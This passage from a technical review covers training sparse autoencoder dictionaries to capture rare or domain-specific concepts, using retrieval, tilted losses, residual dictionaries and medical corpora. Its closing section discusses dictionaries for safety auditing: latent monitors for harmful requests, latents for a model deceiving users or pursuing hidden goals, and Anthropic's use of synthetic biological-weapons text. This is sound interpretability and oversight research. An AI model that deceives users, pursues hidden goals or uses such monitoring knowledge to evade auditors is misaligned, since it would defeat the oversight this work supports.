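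On the arXiv papers, TracIn reranking gave the lowest perplexity, followed by dense retrieval alone, BM25 alone, and the control. Reranking gave similar results whether BM25 or dense retrieval had selected the candidates. On the instruction data, dense retrieval still beat BM25, which did much worse than it had on the arXiv papers. This is probably because BM25's keyword search favours documents that share the notation and stock phrases of research papers, which are less common in questions written for students.

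Training repeatedly on the seed set had a similar effect, improving results on arXiv papers and worsening them on the instruction data. The seed set fills little more than two batches of 4,096 tokens, so a run of 1,000 updates would go through it about 445 times. The dictionary can then learn the format of those particular papers.

Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxic text, expanding 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million. Dense retrieval with reranking did best, followed by dense retrieval alone, BM25 with reranking, BM25 alone and the control. In both subjects, adding reranking to dense retrieval helped only slightly, so dense retrieval alone is probably enough for most purposes.

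The ranking provides little information about rare concepts, because they barely affect an average such as perplexity. The run also used less than a third of the retrieved tokens, since 1,000 updates at the stated batch size use about 4.1 million activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the remaining text would have helped.

### Whether a rare token means a rare concept

The main evidence about rare concepts is the token count described earlier. The dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the control, and both dictionaries had an L0 of 100 on the test text. Many of the additional tokens were physics terms, which is encouraging.

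But a latent can promote a token without representing its concept. For example, it might promote "boson" because it responds to particle physics in general, or to a word that often comes before "boson".

Random token lists would also cover much of the vocabulary. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with ten tokens each has 163,840 places to fill. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so about 47% of them would appear on at least one list if the lists were random. The control has the same number of places, so the difference in coverage between the two dictionaries is much more informative than the coverage of either one alone.

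A more direct test would be to apply sparse probing to a sample of the newly covered terms, for example by checking whether a single latent separates passages about bosons from passages about other particles.

Muhamed and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, explain latents and use each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The predictions were no more accurate for the dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text than for the control. The researchers suggest that finer latents are harder to describe. If so, a dictionary's average score on this test is a poor guide to whether it covers rare concepts.

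### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a fine-tuned dictionary is more useful for editing a model. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies where the task is to predict the person's profession. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 24.4%.

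A method called SHIFT tries to repair such a classifier without new training labels. It replaces the model's activations with dictionary latents, finds the latents that most affect the classifier's answers and removes those irrelevant to the task. Muhamed and colleagues ran SHIFT with general dictionaries trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, then with the same dictionaries fine-tuned on 8 million tokens retrieved using a seed set of five biographies. They repeated the comparison with only the first 4,096 of the general dictionary's 32,768 latents, to imitate a general dictionary that lacks the relevant ones.

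| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy after removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to 4,096 latents, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The headline gain of 12.5 percentage points comes from the first column. Retraining the classifier shrank the fine-tuned dictionary's gain to half a point at full width. Fine-tuning mattered much more for the narrow dictionary, where the gap after retraining was over 31 points. A classifier trained on correct labels for the balanced set reached 91.9%.

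The experiment is a weak test of rare concepts because gender isn't rare. Pronouns and first names are among the most common words in any corpus, and the general dictionary already had many latents for them. Fine-tuning added more latents for gender, nursing and academic work to the set that affected the classifier. It raised the number of latents active above a small threshold from 602 to 908. Some of the improvement may come from this increase, which gave the method more latents to remove.

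The choice of latents also relied on information that SHIFT is meant to work without. Muhamed and colleagues ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, rather than having a person judge which ones concern gender, and used labelled validation data to choose how many to remove, up to 200. The comparison between the two dictionaries is fair because both were treated this way, but a person choosing latents from their descriptions might not do as well with either.

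### Weighting the worst errors

Retrieval makes a subject more common, but, as noted earlier, the most common concepts within it may still take most of the latents. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* describes the general problem: minimising the average loss works poorly when average performance isn't what matters. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes the tilted loss as a remedy:

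$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i} \right) .$$

$L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla \tilde{L} = \sum_i w_i \nabla L_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j}} .$$

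Suppose a batch has four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 2 and 8, and the last contains a concept without a latent.

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3.00 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 0.1 | 3.47 | 19.5%, 19.5%, 21.6%, 39.3% |
| 1 | 6.62 | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 99.6% |

At a tilt of 1, the dictionary learns almost entirely from the token in each batch that it reconstructs worst. If a concept appears in a batch, its frequency no longer determines how much it counts there. But a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in only about one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, and tilting can't help in the others.

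Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. For $N$ tokens and a tilt of $t$, the tilted loss is at most $(\ln N)/t$ below the largest loss, so with 4,096 tokens and a tilt of 500, it is within 0.02 of the worst token's loss. Both settings therefore amount to minimising the maximum loss. If each example is one token, 1,000 updates train the autoencoder mostly on about 1,000 tokens, the worst in each batch. The right tilt also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them by ten multiplies the squared error by a hundred, which has the same effect on that part of the loss as multiplying the tilt by a hundred.

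### Why tilting may favour noise

A high loss doesn't always mean that a concept lacks a latent. Garbled text, such as random characters or a badly decoded web page, can also have a high reconstruction error, and so can a token whose context combines many concepts that the dictionary already covers. High-norm tokens are the clearest case, because even a small relative error on one can add as much loss as missing a whole concept. If a pipeline keeps these tokens, a tilted run may therefore train mostly on them. Farthest-point sampling, the selection method that Ghosh and colleagues tested, also shifted training towards longer vectors.

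Researchers use a negative tilt to protect against outliers. With $t = -1$, the token with a loss of 8 has a weight of only 0.04%. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove guarantees against noisy training outliers for negative tilts. Muhamed and colleagues use a large positive tilt, which amplifies the same outliers.

Tilting also doesn't specifically reward a dedicated latent. Suppose ten related rare concepts each have a loss of 100 without a latent, and the dictionary can add only one. A broad latent with cosine similarity 0.8 to all ten lowers every loss, and so the maximum, to 51, as in the earlier table. A latent dedicated to one concept lowers that concept's loss to 19 but leaves the other nine at 100, so the maximum doesn't change and tilted training favors the broad latent.

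### What tilted training produced

In a small first test, Muhamed and colleagues trained dictionaries of 64 latents on a one-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. With a tilt of one billion, the largest errors fell, the average error rose slightly, and errors on rare tokens became lower and less variable. The decoder directions were also more spread out, with 40 principal components needed to explain the variance that 21 explained for the ordinary dictionary. However, 16 of the 64 latents were active per token, so these dictionaries were hardly sparse.

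Some latents also became very specific, such as one for the article "an" when it introduces something new in a story, while others became broader. One of the broader latents responded to children's stories and simple narratives in general, so it distinguished very little within a corpus of children's stories.

They then combined tilting with dense retrieval on physics and toxic text. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by the tilted dictionaries. But that measure sets each dictionary's total coverage to 100%, so a dictionary that lost common tokens without gaining rare ones would also appear to improve. On the toxic text, the curves for the two tilts overlapped, as expected from the calculation about the maximum.

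Latents in the tilted physics dictionaries tended to fire on more tokens, and their explanations predicted activations better than those for the control or the dictionary fine-tuned without tilting. This fits the calculation with ten concepts, since broad latents are easier to explain. However, broad latents are less useful for finding one particular concept. Muhamed and colleagues recommend tilting for detecting rare material and ordinary training for precise control.

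The tilted dictionaries' reconstruction was competitive only in a narrow range of sparsity, at an L0 of about 85 to 100 for physics and 100 to 140 for toxic text. Outside those ranges, their errors were higher. The researchers attribute this partly to the optimiser and suggest adjusting the sparsity penalty during training.

Their mathematical argument for more interpretable latents doesn't hold up. It says that a dictionary is more interpretable if its latent activations have a shorter description, and it models each latent as on or off. If a latent is on with probability $p$, describing it takes

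$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits per example. In their illustration, 900 examples belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. Tilting raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.12 in the majority and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the minority. They calculate an extra cost of 0.031 bits per majority example and a saving of 0.531 per minority example, for a net saving of 25.2 bits per latent. But $H(0.12)$ is 0.529 and $H(0.10)$ is 0.469, so the extra cost is 0.060. Over the 900 examples that adds 54.3 bits, against a saving of 53.1, so tilting makes the description slightly longer. Other numbers would give a saving, but the argument assumes the change in probabilities and doesn't derive it from the tilted loss.

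### Later evidence and newer selection methods

Lim and colleagues used tilted training as a baseline in 2026 when they compared dictionaries on unfamiliar text. They tested 12 cases, covering two models, two kinds of dictionary and three kinds of text. Tilted training gave a higher nComp than the ordinary dictionary in 5 cases and a lower one in 7. The loss change was smaller in 7 cases and larger in 5. The biggest improvement raised nComp from 1.425 to 1.762, for the Pythia SAE on hallucination prompts, but the overall pattern is close to what chance would give.

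That result is evidence against the idea that tilting alone makes a dictionary robust to new subjects. It is weaker evidence about rare concepts. The tilted dictionaries were trained only on the original corpus, so the comparison did not include tilting combined with retrieved text. Also, nComp measures the effect of the most important latents on a prediction, so a dictionary could gain many useful rare latents without changing its nComp score.

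A competing approach is to improve the training and leave the data unchanged. Vafaii and colleagues changed how the standard designs were trained, for example by reviving inactive latents, lowering the learning rate towards the end and retuning the sparsity. On data with known concepts, these changes substantially improved recovery, including for the rarest concepts, although their own method still did better. The modified runs used one seed. Any comparison of text-selection methods should start from a well-tuned training setup, because a poorly tuned dictionary may miss rare concepts that it could have learned from the same text.

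*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses a dictionary to select data for training other models. It trains a TopK SAE on embeddings from CLIP, the image and caption model, and uses the latents to score training examples for how well they cover common factors and how many rare ones they contain. The same method could select text for a new dictionary by favouring documents that activate an existing dictionary's rare latents, but it would find only concepts that already have latents. Choosing documents by reconstruction error would also find concepts without latents, though it would collect the same noise that tilted training amplifies. TracIn partly avoids both problems because it uses the direction of the error and requires a match with the seed set, but a candidate's score still depends on the latents it activates in the existing dictionary.

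## Training, fine-tuning or extending a dictionary for one domain

Researchers with text on one subject can train a new dictionary on it or adapt an existing one. The choice affects how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations on that subject, whether it has latents for the subject's concepts, and whether it still works on ordinary text.

### Ways to use the same text

| Method | What trains | What happens to the general latents |
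|---|---|---|
| Domain dictionary | a new dictionary, on the subject text | it never has them |
| Fine-tuned dictionary | the whole general dictionary | any of them can change |
| Decoder-only fine-tuning | the decoder | they fire as before but add different directions |
| Added latents | only the new latents | their weights stay fixed, but new latents can take their places among the active ones |
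| Residual dictionary | a second, small dictionary | they stay the same |

Decoder-only fine-tuning needs the least text. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses it on image generators, storing at most 900 activations per position in some experiments. Like the decoder rotation described earlier, decoder-only fine-tuning can't make a latent respond to anything new. The next section covers oversampling, which mixes text on the subject into a broad corpus and which Anthropic used to look for latents about biological weapons.

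The term "specialized SAE" has two meanings in this literature. Muhamed and colleagues use it for a fine-tuned dictionary, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows them. In the textbook experiment described below, it means a residual dictionary.

### The residual objective

A residual dictionary learns what a frozen general dictionary gets wrong. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call their version SAE Boost. If $\hat{x}$ is the general dictionary's reconstruction of the activation $x$, the error is $e = x - \hat{x}$. The residual dictionary reads $x$ and predicts $e$:

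$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the sparsity penalty. There is no decoder bias, so the residual dictionary adds nothing when none of its latents is active. At inference, the two outputs are summed, and a researcher can add one residual dictionary for each of $N$ subjects:

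$$x \approx \hat{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}^{(i)} .$$

This is very close to adding latents to a dictionary and training only those. With the old latents frozen, the reconstruction error of the extended dictionary is

$$\|x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})\|_2^2 = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 ,$$

which is the same objective. The methods differ when old and new latents compete. In an extended BatchTopK dictionary, a new latent can push an old one out of the active set, which changes $\hat{x}$. A residual dictionary has its own allowance of active latents, so $\hat{x}$ stays fixed.

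The objective also favours concepts that the general dictionary misses. In the earlier example, where the concept has length 10 and $\lambda = 2$, a dedicated latent in the general dictionary leaves an error of length 1, which is too short for a second latent to reduce the loss. If the general dictionary has no latent for the concept, the error has length 10, and a residual latent reduces the loss by 81 per occurrence.

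When a general dictionary only partly covers a concept, the direction of a residual latent can be misleading. Suppose the input is $10d$, where $d$ is the concept's direction, and a broader general latent with direction $b$ activates at 7. If $b$ has cosine similarity 0.8 with $d$, the error $10d - 7b$ has a length of about 6.1. A residual latent that learns this error has a cosine similarity of only 0.72 with the concept and 0.16 with the broader latent. A dictionary trained from scratch could learn $d$ itself, which has a similarity of 0.8 with the broader latent. By the usual 0.7 threshold, the residual latent would count as new and the latent for $d$ would not, though both represent the same concept.

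### Textbooks and Gemma 2B

In 2024, an interpretability researcher compared three of these methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2B. The general dictionary had 32,768 latents, 16 times the length of the activation vector, and was trained on ordinary web text. Each subject corpus contained 1 million to 10 million tokens from textbooks on a subject such as high-school biology or college mathematics. The researcher fine-tuned the general dictionary on each corpus, and also trained a domain dictionary and a residual dictionary with 4,096 latents each.

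The experiment measured loss against the general dictionary. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's own loss on the textbooks, $H_{\text{gen}}$ its loss with the general dictionary's reconstructions and $H$ its loss with those of the new dictionary, the share of the gap that remains is

$$\frac{H - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_{\text{gen}} - H_{\text{orig}}} .$$

If a model's loss is 2.0 on its own, 2.2 with the original dictionary's reconstructions and 2.05 with the new dictionary's, the new dictionary has recovered 75% of the gap left by the original. This measure is more sensitive than the usual loss recovered, which would rise only from 98% to 99.5% if replacing the activations with zeros gave a loss of 12.0.

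At the same L0, counting the general dictionary's active latents in the residual method's total, the fine-tuned and domain dictionaries recovered slightly more loss than the residual dictionary. The domain dictionary had an eighth as many latents as the fine-tuned one and did about as well, so a small dictionary may be enough if reconstruction within one subject is the only aim.

The latents themselves were very different. On OpenWebText, typical residual latents fired much less often than those of the domain or fine-tuned dictionaries, and the fine-tuned dictionary's frequency histogram was almost identical to the general dictionary's. The researcher also measured each latent's novelty by its highest cosine similarity with any general latent. The novelty histograms showed the same pattern for decoder directions, and even more clearly for encoder directions. Fine-tuning had hardly changed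 the encoders, so the latents fired on the same text as before and a person reading their top examples would give them the same labels. The novelty scores favour residual latents for the geometric reason above, but this bias doesn't affect the frequency result.

To test quality, two people scored 100 random latents from the mathematics domain dictionary and 100 from the residual one, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. They gave a latent 0 if it had nothing to do with mathematics, 1 if it was loosely connected, such as one for the word "dimension", and 2 if it was strongly connected, such as one for base cases in proofs by induction. Residual latents tended to score higher, and a repeat with biology gave a similar result. The raters also marked latents they especially liked, 22 of 200 from the residual dictionaries and 7 of 200 from the domain ones. A difference that large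 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the marks reflect the raters' personal taste.

The experiment covered one layer of one small model, and the combined residual set-up had 12.5% more latents than the fine-tuned dictionary. The quality test also gave higher scores for subject-specificity. A domain dictionary should score lower on this, because some of its 4,096 latents have to represent verbs, punctuation and everything else the general dictionary already covers.

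### How fine-tuning could still cover rare tokens

Muhamed and colleagues found that fine-tuning on retrieved physics text covered more rare physics tokens. This seems to contradict the textbook result, but they can both be true because the measurements concern different halves of the dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues counted tokens using the ten that each latent promotes most, which depend only on decoder directions, while the textbook experiment found the least change in the encoders.

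A small change to a latent's decoder direction can change the list of ten tokens that best match it. If fine-tuning turns the direction until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.95, the new direction has a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$ perpendicular to the original. If Gemma's 256,000 token directions were random, the tenth-best match for a random decoder direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Real token directions aren't random, but if the new component points toward a physics term, that term can easily enter the list while the latent still fires on the same text.

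The run that produced the token count was also short, at about 4 million activations, which is within the range of the textbook corpora. Muhamed and colleagues compared how often each latent fired on physics papers in the fine-tuned dictionary and in the control. The distribution of differences peaked at zero, so many latents fired about as often in both. The fine-tuned dictionary shifted towards latents that fired more often, so its encoders probably changed somewhat.

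If this explanation is right, fine-tuning for a few million tokens mostly improves what existing latents contribute to the reconstruction, which may also help with editing the model's output. It does little for someone who wants a detector for a rare physics concept, because no latent has learned to fire on that concept.

Longer fine-tuning changes the dictionary much more. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned for a billion tokens, and the result behaved very differently on general text.

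### SAE Boost

The main experiments used layer 24 of the Qwen2.5 7B base model. The general dictionary was trained on FineWeb-Edu with 50 active latents per token. Each residual dictionary had 1,024 latents, with five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from one subject. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the test with a public Llama Scope dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text | Model | Explained variance, general → with residual | Loss, general → with residual | L0, general → with residual |
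|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 57 → 62 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 | 54 → 59 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 47 → 52 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 | 52 → 57 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 56 → 61 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 | 55 → 60 |

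Explained variance improved most where the general dictionary was worst. Qwen's dictionary, trained on English educational pages, left more than half of the variance on Russian text unexplained. For Japanese, explained variance rose from 0.348 to 0.695. The Llama dictionary was much better on Russian from the start and gained only 0.056.

On general text, adding a residual dictionary changed explained variance by less than 1%, probably because most of its latents stay inactive there. Using all three Qwen residual dictionaries together lowered general explained variance only from 0.719 to 0.712–0.715, and each subject kept nearly all of its gain. Each residual dictionary is trained separately on the general dictionary's errors, so two of them can correct the same error twice. If the error has length 10 and each dictionary predicts 9 of it, their sum overshoots by 8 and leaves a squared error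 of 64, compared with 1 for a single dictionary. This should be rare for subjects as different as Russian and chemistry, but it might happen with two overlapping medical corpora.

Koriagin and colleagues compared the method with alternatives that used the same billion tokens. "Stitching" here means fine-tuning the whole dictionary, then copying the 1,024 latents that changed most back into the original.

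| Method, Qwen with UN debates | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual dictionary | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Added latents, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Added latents, copied from the most active | 0.770 | 64 | 0.714 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

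On the debates, the randomly initialised latents matched the residual dictionary but used three more active latents per token. Koriagin and colleagues also tried a residual dictionary with ten active latents, which reached an explained variance of 0.781 at an L0 of 66. Interpolating between their two residual settings gives about 0.778 at an L0 of 64, so the residual dictionary's advantage at equal sparsity is roughly 0.004. The paper doesn't report variation between seeds, so this difference could easily be noise. On chemistry and Russian, the added latents explained slightly more variance (0.726 against 0.716 and 0.741 against 0.725), but with 4 and 9 more active latents. Because both methods share an objective, a near tie is expected. In practice, the residual dictionary has the advantage that it leaves the old latents' activations unchanged and can be switched off.

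The evidence about what the residual latents represent is thinner. An automated test scored how well explanations of latents predicted where they fire, averaging 0.75 for the chemistry residual latents and 0.67 for a sample of general ones. But the residual latents were tested on chemistry text and the general ones on FineWeb-Edu, and one set of texts may be easier. Koriagin and colleagues also listed the nearest general latents for five chosen residual latents. The nearest to a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Given the geometry above, a general latent that partly covers oxygen needn't appear on such a list. Checking which general latents fire on mentions of oxygen would be a better test.

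The lower loss isn't conclusive evidence of learning either. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values had about the same cross-entropy loss as fully trained ones, but their explained variance was 12% to 13% lower. The large gains in explained variance on Russian and chemistry are therefore better evidence of learning.

### Forgetting

Full fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction of the debates, with 15% of the variance unexplained against 23% for the residual dictionary, and it used fewer active latents. This agrees with the textbook experiment. But full fine-tuning made reconstruction of general text worse, raising the unexplained share from 28% to 48.5%. After fine-tuning on chemistry, explained variance on general text fell to 0.448 and L0 rose to 95.

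The training objective does not preserve latents for concepts that the subject text lacks. A latent that never fires gets no reconstruction gradient, and methods that revive dead latents may reuse it for something else. Latents that fire on both general and subject text drift towards their meaning in the subject. The higher L0 suggests that the activation thresholds are another cause. Koriagin and colleagues set each dictionary's thresholds on its own training text, and thresholds that let about 50 latents through on UN speeches may let many more through on ordinary web pages.

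Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data reduces forgetting. Koriagin and colleagues varied the mixture and the length of training, and found that the residual dictionary still gave a better balance between general and domain text, and needed no general text for training.

Forgetting matters when one dictionary has to handle both general and domain-specific text, as in a monitor for a deployed assistant. It matters much less to someone studying how a model handles chemistry, who can keep a copy of the general dictionary and use the fine-tuned one only on chemistry.

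A residual dictionary can also damage general performance if it is trained on too few tokens. Koriagin and colleagues report that training on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and that the interference became negligible beyond 200 million. A figure caption in the same paper says the damage occurs below 50 million. The textbook corpora were far smaller than any of these thresholds. The residual latents trained on them rarely fired on web text, which should limit the damage, but the experiment didn't measure reconstruction on that text. Anyone with a small corpus should therefore test a residual dictionary on general text before leaving it on.

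### Medical dictionaries trained from scratch

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue for abandoning general dictionaries, because training on text from one domain frees latents that would otherwise represent common patterns in a broad corpus. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers (50 million tokens). The dictionaries for the 9B model ranged from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents.

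The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries across sparsity levels and recovered more of the model's loss. A gain of this size is plausible, since full fine-tuning on UN debates raised explained variance by 0.157. But Gemma Scope dictionaries are a weak baseline because they aren't specialised for medicine, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare their dictionaries with a fine-tuned Gemma Scope dictionary or a residual one. They also don't describe a held-out test set, so part of the gain may come from testing the dictionaries on their training text.

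The corpus covers a narrow range of medical text. About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a collection of entrance-exam questions, and every example has the same layout. O'Neill and colleagues chose the uniform layout so that fewer latents would represent formatting. The repeated structure may also make the activations easier to reconstruct than activations from clinical notes or journal articles.

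Their most distinctive claim concerns the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. If a dictionary lacks a latent for a concept, the concept's direction stays in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the original activation. They therefore fit the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from $x$ and report how much of the error's variance it explains, $R^2$. They then add the prediction to the reconstruction and measure the share of the activation's variance that is still unexplained, which they call nonlinear:

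$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\!\left(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\right).$$

The medical dictionaries' errors were less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries had captured most of the linear structure, leaving an error that was smaller and more purely nonlinear. They also conclude that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for its domain.

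The measurements support only part of this. The nonlinear share was higher for the medical dictionaries, and because it is a share of the activation's variance, it measures the absolute size of the nonlinear error. Suppose Gemma Scope leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and half of that is linearly predictable, while a medical dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and a tenth of that is linearly predictable. The nonlinear error is then 15% of the variance for Gemma Scope and 18% for the medical dictionary, even though the medical dictionary's total error is smaller.

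A dictionary can also have a low $R^2$ without having learned every feature, because rare concepts barely affect $R^2$. A missing concept of length 10 that appears on one token in a million adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. If the total error is 30, capturing that concept would lower $R^2$ by about 3 in a million, so a dictionary could miss thousands of such concepts and still have a low $R^2$.

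The interpretability results have a similar gap. The medical dictionaries have latents for infectious mononucleosis, the femur and taste sensations, with explanation scores from 0.94 to 1.00. The Gemma Scope examples include latents for "often", "get" and "used", with scores of 0.98 and 0.99. Both lists are selections, and their high scores show that the latents differ in subject matter, not in how well people can describe them. The evaluation covered at most 1,000 latents per dictionary and excluded any with fewer than 250 activating examples. With 256-token passages, a latent had to fire in at least about one passage in 770 to be included, so the test left out the rare latents that a domain dictionary should be best at finding.

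The paper's discussion also says that steering experiments confirmed more precise control over the model, but the paper reports no steering results.

### What a narrow corpus costs

A small corpus limits how wide a useful dictionary can be. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, described earlier, measured how many distinct web-text activations a dictionary needs before adding more stops improving reconstruction. With a training budget of 1.28 billion activations, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed at least 20 million distinct activations, and one with 128,000 needed at least 160 million. The minimum was about 1,200 per latent at every width tested.

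| Corpus | Distinct tokens | Latents it supports at 1,200 each | Latents trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, one subject | 1–10 million | 800–8,000 | 4,096 |
| Medical questions | 49 million | 41,000 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 |
| One SAE Boost subject | 1 billion | 830,000 | 1,024 |

The widest medical dictionary had only 47 tokens per latent, and repeating the text doesn't make up for the shortage. A 16,000-latent dictionary trained on 1 million activations, repeated 128 times, explained 58.0% of the variance on held-out web text, while one trained on 128 million different activations explained 63.9%. The tokens-per-latent rule is only a rough guide for specialised text. Mathematical text needed twice as many tokens per latent as web text, while a corpus of near-identical exam questions might need fewer. The rule also covers only reconstruction, not whether the latents have settled.

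In a narrow corpus, many extra latents probably learn finer versions of concepts that already have a latent. If a subject has few concepts and each is common, splitting a fracture latent into one for questions and one for answer options may lower the loss more than covering a new concept would. Some splits are useful, such as separate latents for different fractures. Splits that follow the layout of the text are not useful, and they are hard to notice if every document has the same layout. O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrowing the domain reduces splitting and absorption, but they report no measurement of either. They object that the standard absorption test uses words that begin with a given letter, which reveals little about medicine. An equivalent test with medical categories, such as whether a latent for infections misses particular diseases, would answer their objection.

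A less obvious drawback is that a latent's label may hold only within the domain. One of the medical latents responds to "lapse", and its examples include mitral valve prolapse and uterine prolapse. Someone who saw only those examples could reasonably label it "organ prolapse", and that label could pass tests on medical text. On news articles, the same latent might fire on "collapse" or "relapse".

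Base rates make this worse, because even a latent that behaves identically everywhere is less precise where its concept is rarer. Suppose a latent fires on every mention of a disease, which makes up one token in 10,000 of medical text, and also on a few look-alike words that make up one token in 100,000 of any text. About 91% of its activations are correct on medical text, but only about 1% are correct on web text, where the disease accounts for one token in 10 million.

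Raters in the textbook experiment partly guarded against this by reading each latent's top examples from both the textbooks and OpenWebText. Some latents fired too rarely on web text for this to help. A mathematics latent for associativity, for example, never fired there, so only the textbook examples support its label. To test the label elsewhere, someone would have to write ordinary sentences, such as ones about grouping and order, that could activate the latent by mistake.

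## Dictionaries trained on safety-relevant text

Auditors check a model for behaviour its developers don't want, such as helping with dangerous requests, deceiving users or pursuing a hidden goal. Testing the model on many prompts can miss behaviour that is rare or that nobody thought to provoke. An auditor could also use latents, for example by monitoring a latent for harmful requests while people use the model, or by checking whether a deception latent fires while the model's answers look innocent. Both methods require a dictionary that contains such latents.

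Broad text often covers lying and crime, and a wide general dictionary has latents for these subjects. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, including the production of biological weapons. They cautioned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. A model can learn to represent lying from a novel with a dishonest character, but the novel doesn't show an assistant misleading its user. A dictionary trained on such text may therefore have a latent for deception as a subject but none for the model's own deception.

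### Where the text comes from

Real conversations are the easiest source of safety-relevant text. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes many harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. But users rarely ask about the most dangerous subjects in detail, and conversations with a well-behaved model contain no examples of hidden goals.

Researchers can have a language model write documents on the missing subject, or collect output from a model they deliberately trained to misbehave. If they run this output through an ordinary model, however, they record the activations of a model reading bad behaviour, which may differ from those of a model behaving badly. To record activations during misbehaviour, researchers have to run the misaligned model.

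Synthetic text also has a style, and its stylistic features can be much more common than the dangerous concepts it contains. Suppose synthetic documents make up 1% of the training mix, and in them a stock phrase appears once per 50 tokens and the dangerous concept once per 2,000. In the whole mix, the phrase then occurs 200 times per million tokens and the concept 5 times. By the relation that Templeton and colleagues measured, a concept must occur about 7.6 times per million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with 131,072 live latents. The dictionary would probably learn the phrase and miss the concept. The phrase's latent would still fire on most of the dangerous documents in the mix, so someone labelling it from those examples could easily mistake it for a danger latent.

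### Adding biological-weapons text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes, describes an attempt to get latents for biological weapons. The team searched its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million latents, and found few specific to the subject. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

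The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important latent responded to text about dispersing viral particles. Anthropic presents this as a possible solution to the coverage problem, since learning every concept in a layer might take more compute than pretraining the model.

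The note doesn't give the share of synthetic text in the mix or the width of the new dictionary. It also includes no second run on the broad mix, so some of the change could be due to the seed. Still, a dictionary with 34 million latents had already failed to produce many specific latents, so seed variation is unlikely to explain all of it. A broad dictionary of similar size would probably have represented these prompts with its general latents for dangerous materials.

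### Classifiers built on the new latents

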